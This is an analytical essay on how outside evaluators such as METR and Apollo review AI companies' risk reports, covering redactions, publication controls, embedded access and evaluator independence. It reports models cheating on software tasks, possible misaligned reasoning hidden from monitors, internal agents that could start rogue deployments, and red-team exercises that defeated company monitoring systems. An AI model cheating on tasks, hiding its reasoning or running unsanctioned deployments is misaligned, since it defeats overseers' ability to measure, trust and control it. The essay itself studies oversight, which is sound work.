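METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its verdict would rest on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. Another was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning.

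Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the risk report.

METR's main disagreement with the final report was also about how much a model's written reasoning reveals. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. METR considered this unlikely and still agreed that the risk was low, though with slightly less confidence.

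METR uncovered the mistake by asking a second question, not by running an experiment, and people at Anthropic found the evidence. Shlegeris got missing facts from OpenAI in much the same way. METR's success is therefore evidence that reviewers who can question the company have an advantage over those who only read what it publishes, rather than evidence that institutions have an advantage over individuals.

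### What METR took on trust

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. To test those answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

One interview is a weak check. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong and would say so in private. An interview with one of them, chosen at random, would expose the error 10% of the time. Fifteen interviews would expose it 79% of the time. (The one in ten is invented, and volunteers aren't a random sample.)

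METR also relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These helped to show that the new model was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors. METR received an explanation of the method but could not verify the figures directly, so it had to trust Anthropic. Readers had to trust METR's judgment of the estimates because Anthropic removed them from the public report, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

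Anthropic also told METR that it had received no whistleblower reports of broken safety rules relating to sabotage. An outsider has almost no way to check a statement like that.

Anthropic showed METR the report with and without the redactions and asked it to comment publicly on whether they were justified. METR thought they were, on balance, and persuaded Anthropic to tell readers roughly what kind of information about the models' capabilities it had removed. Readers who can't see the redacted text at least know that someone outside the company has read it.

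An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by then. Reviews should lead to such fixes, but readers get a flattering picture of the company's first attempt because they see a report that METR helped improve, followed by METR's fairly positive opinion of it.

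### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR reviewed another Anthropic sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, using an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this copy contained five passages the public couldn't read, and METR also had a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions.

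The harshest review came in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk, and its earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

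METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own tests, and there were no public reports of the model automating any important field.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its criticism of the argument is more useful because Anthropic will use similar arguments about later models. A company that gets the right answer from a poor survey while its models are weak may get the wrong answer from the same kind of survey once they are strong.

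METR also handled revisions better than it had the year before. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published two reviews, one of the report as submitted and one that accounted for the expected changes. It recommended that people read the first. This let Anthropic improve its report without erasing the record of the original.

Since version 3, Anthropic's scaling policy, its own rules for handling severe risks, has required outside review of some risk reports. That makes it a little harder for Anthropic to drop a reviewer after a review like the one in May. But Anthropic can change the rule, and it still chooses the reviewer.

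### More access and more secrecy

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR carried out its next large project at Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR based its main public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. It estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI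 was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

An outside statistician could challenge any of that, but much of METR's confidence came from other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

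This reason is respectable, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research faster, publishing them could speed up a race that worries METR too. It is also awkward, because readers would most need the same information to judge whether the research is getting out of hand. In 2025 METR saw fairly little, and Anthropic made fairly few redactions. A year later METR saw far more, but the public saw a smaller share of the important information. Deeper access will probably keep having this effect, because more of the evidence is secret the further inside a company an assessor goes.

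Some private information became public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

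The public sentence was firmer than the private one, though not false, and the difference made the company look further from danger. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed, and Mowshowitz, who reviewed the same report in August, had only the public one. But I doubt that spotting the difference required an institute's staff. One named person with both documents and permission to compare them in public would have been enough.

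### The right to stop a report

The companies' control over what METR and other assessors publish has taken several forms.

| Assessment | What the company could do | What the assessor could tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | That Anthropic had made no changes |
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its private information, or leave without anyone being told | Which redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
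| METR's post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right, and that METR had not changed its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Ask for redactions of confidential information, and decline to confirm what staff say | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

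METR's terms did not improve steadily. It could publish its report on four companies without anyone's approval, but about a month later it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish a post about one model.

METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check only for confidential material. It also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. The post gives this some support, because it reported that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. But readers can't see posts that a company has blocked, so one published critical post is weak evidence about how the company uses its power to block them. METR itself warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

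The cheating also made the measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied. Different publication terms would not have made that conclusion firmer.

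### What an assessor leaves out

For the May report, METR assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR a good deal of private information and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could use in the public version, and METR then wrote that version. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

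A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to suspect a fifth.

METR also described how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and objected to redactions only when they were fairly important. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question.

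The last admission is less damaging than it may sound, because any careful author leaves out claims they can't defend. Even so, METR's account is some of the best direct evidence for the third position. METR takes no money from these companies, yet it made choices in their favour because it wanted to work with them again. One reader of the report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

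Under DeAngelo's theory of audit firms, an institute that works with every large developer should depend less on each of them. That may hold for Anthropic or Google individually, but an institute that annoys one developer may worry about how the others will react, and it could not produce a report covering all of them without their help.

### Embedding at Anthropic

The balance between companies and evaluators may have shifted in September 2026, when companies began publicly promising evaluators access. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage quoted by Gyges, Amodei wanted the team to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He said that Anthropic would start immediately, whatever other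 companies did. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, as Anthropic describes it, commits them to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser because a partnership can involve very little access.

A company that has publicly promised to use an evaluator needs one, and few organisations can do the work. In principle, this lets METR ask for better terms than it could get in February.

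Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the company can't veto the evaluators' conclusions. This is clearly better than the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. As the November assessment showed, a right to redact can still have much of the same effect as a veto, although the assessor can always state the verdict and say that evidence is missing.

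Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence. In its view, an independent evaluator can't hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. METR only loosely meets the condition on dependence, because it relies on free access to the companies' models and its six embedded staff need Anthropic's equipment and accounts to do their job.

Besides METR's social ties and lack of authority, Gyges objects that it has too few people to check Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has an interest here, because Anthropic is discussing an evaluation role with it. But she is right that reviewers need more than access to measure the risk of sabotage.

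Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and with Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models act as intended. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

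Accenture's share alone would be about fourteen times what METR raised in its record six months. That money could relieve the shortage of evaluators, and a firm with many other lines of business is less likely than METR to depend on any one invitation. However, Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it generally benefits when they think AI is safe to adopt. And if Anthropic pays for a large part of a new industry of evaluators, it will have a good deal of influence over which evaluators exist, even if it never asks any of them to change a report. It could also turn to other evaluators if METR became difficult to work with.

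Anthropic admits that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should be able to see, how they should report what they find, or who should fund them.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these organizations can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

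Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims: that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own checks missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

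Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different job. It will help monitor and debug training and report its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but a company that might make another offer is still an odd client for an assessor.

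Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. Without such evidence, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

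The rule has some justification, because staff can be mistaken or out of date, and they may speak more freely if a casual remark can't appear in a report. But employees often know about problems that were never logged, and Anthropic cites direct conversations with employees as one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The rule lets OpenAI decide whether readers learn about problems for which there is no other evidence. It would be safer to let Apollo publish claims that two or more employees made independently, if it labelled them as unconfirmed and included OpenAI's reply.

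Apollo's other terms are stricter on OpenAI. The company may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily but finds the access short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating to the weaker commitment. He hopes he is wrong and that OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step toward full access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

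The AI Evaluator Forum had asked developers to embed several organisations with different viewpoints. OpenAI has formally done so with four, but they will mostly answer different questions. Apollo and METR overlap somewhat, since both will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed, and their findings would be worth comparing. On every other question, readers will again have only one assessor's opinion and no way to tell how much another's would have differed.

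### Verdicts and decisions

Outside assessors have changed companies' reports and some of their practices. Anthropic revised its sabotage report during METR's review in 2025, and METR expected the company to correct the February 2026 report after the review in May. OpenAI adopted recommendations from its assessors for gpt-oss. After METR suggested that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, the company proposed steps toward this for future models.

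No assessment in this period appears to have stopped or delayed a release. The May review could not have done so, because Opus 4.6 was already on sale. METR could say that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and Anthropic could fix the argument while customers kept using the model.

There has also been no proper test of what a company would do with an unwelcome verdict. METR agreed in October 2025, in May 2026 and in its November 2026 review of the August risk report that the risk was low, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI that improves itself. The risk may have been low each time, or an assessor who disagreed might have been slower to say so or might not have been doing the review. The published record fits both explanations, and will until an assessor concludes that a model is too dangerous while its developer still wants to release it.

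The closest case is METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But Anthropic defines the threshold and decides when its models have crossed it, so it can disagree with METR on either point and carry on.

Companies have changed larger decisions for other reasons. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. METR investigated one of these, the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and its work may have added to the pressure to slow down. But the models had already done something embarrassing and harmful in the real world, which is much harder to explain away than an evaluator's opinion that they might do so.

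An assessment can also influence people outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's November findings led many readers to expect faster progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds its own successors. He backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence, which METR's agreement could not force the company to disclose. METR would then have been useful by telling Congress that the redacted evidence exists and matters, even if Anthropic never changes a decision because of METR.

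### Named people inside institutions

METR issues its verdicts as an institution, but several of its people have also spoken or worked under their own names, adding information that the joint verdicts lacked.

Ajeya Cotra was blunter than METR, her employer. In its formal review, METR had called it plausible that the July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra wrote on her own site, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The two statements don't contradict each other, since Cotra was writing in November and had the later assessment. But readers learn more from her sentence about what a well-informed person at METR thinks. METR also benefits when staff publish their own views, because it can keep its own wording cautious without silencing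 them.

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had forecast under his own name that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was around two, with 1.3 at the low end of what it would find unsurprising. Greenblatt was therefore probably wrong, and everyone can see it. Records like this would let readers compare reviewers over time. The miss also makes METR's finding a little more believable. On Mowshowitz's account, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration but reported it anyway, which critics who think they are too ready to see danger have to explain.

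The joint verdict does not show how much the reviewers disagreed. Brinsa says that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment estimated that the rate had doubled, which implies that at least one of them thought otherwise. Publishing each person's estimate, with or without names, would show how far the dissenters were from that figure, for example whether they estimated a factor of 1.8 or 1.2. METR could do this with little effort, and Anthropic would have no obvious grounds for redacting the estimates.

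People working almost alone have also produced new evidence, although the ability to do so is usually the strongest argument for large institutions. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses. In October it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, also successfully and in three weeks. Both exercises required a company willing to let outsiders attack its systems, and testers whose employers the company trusted to keep the results safe.
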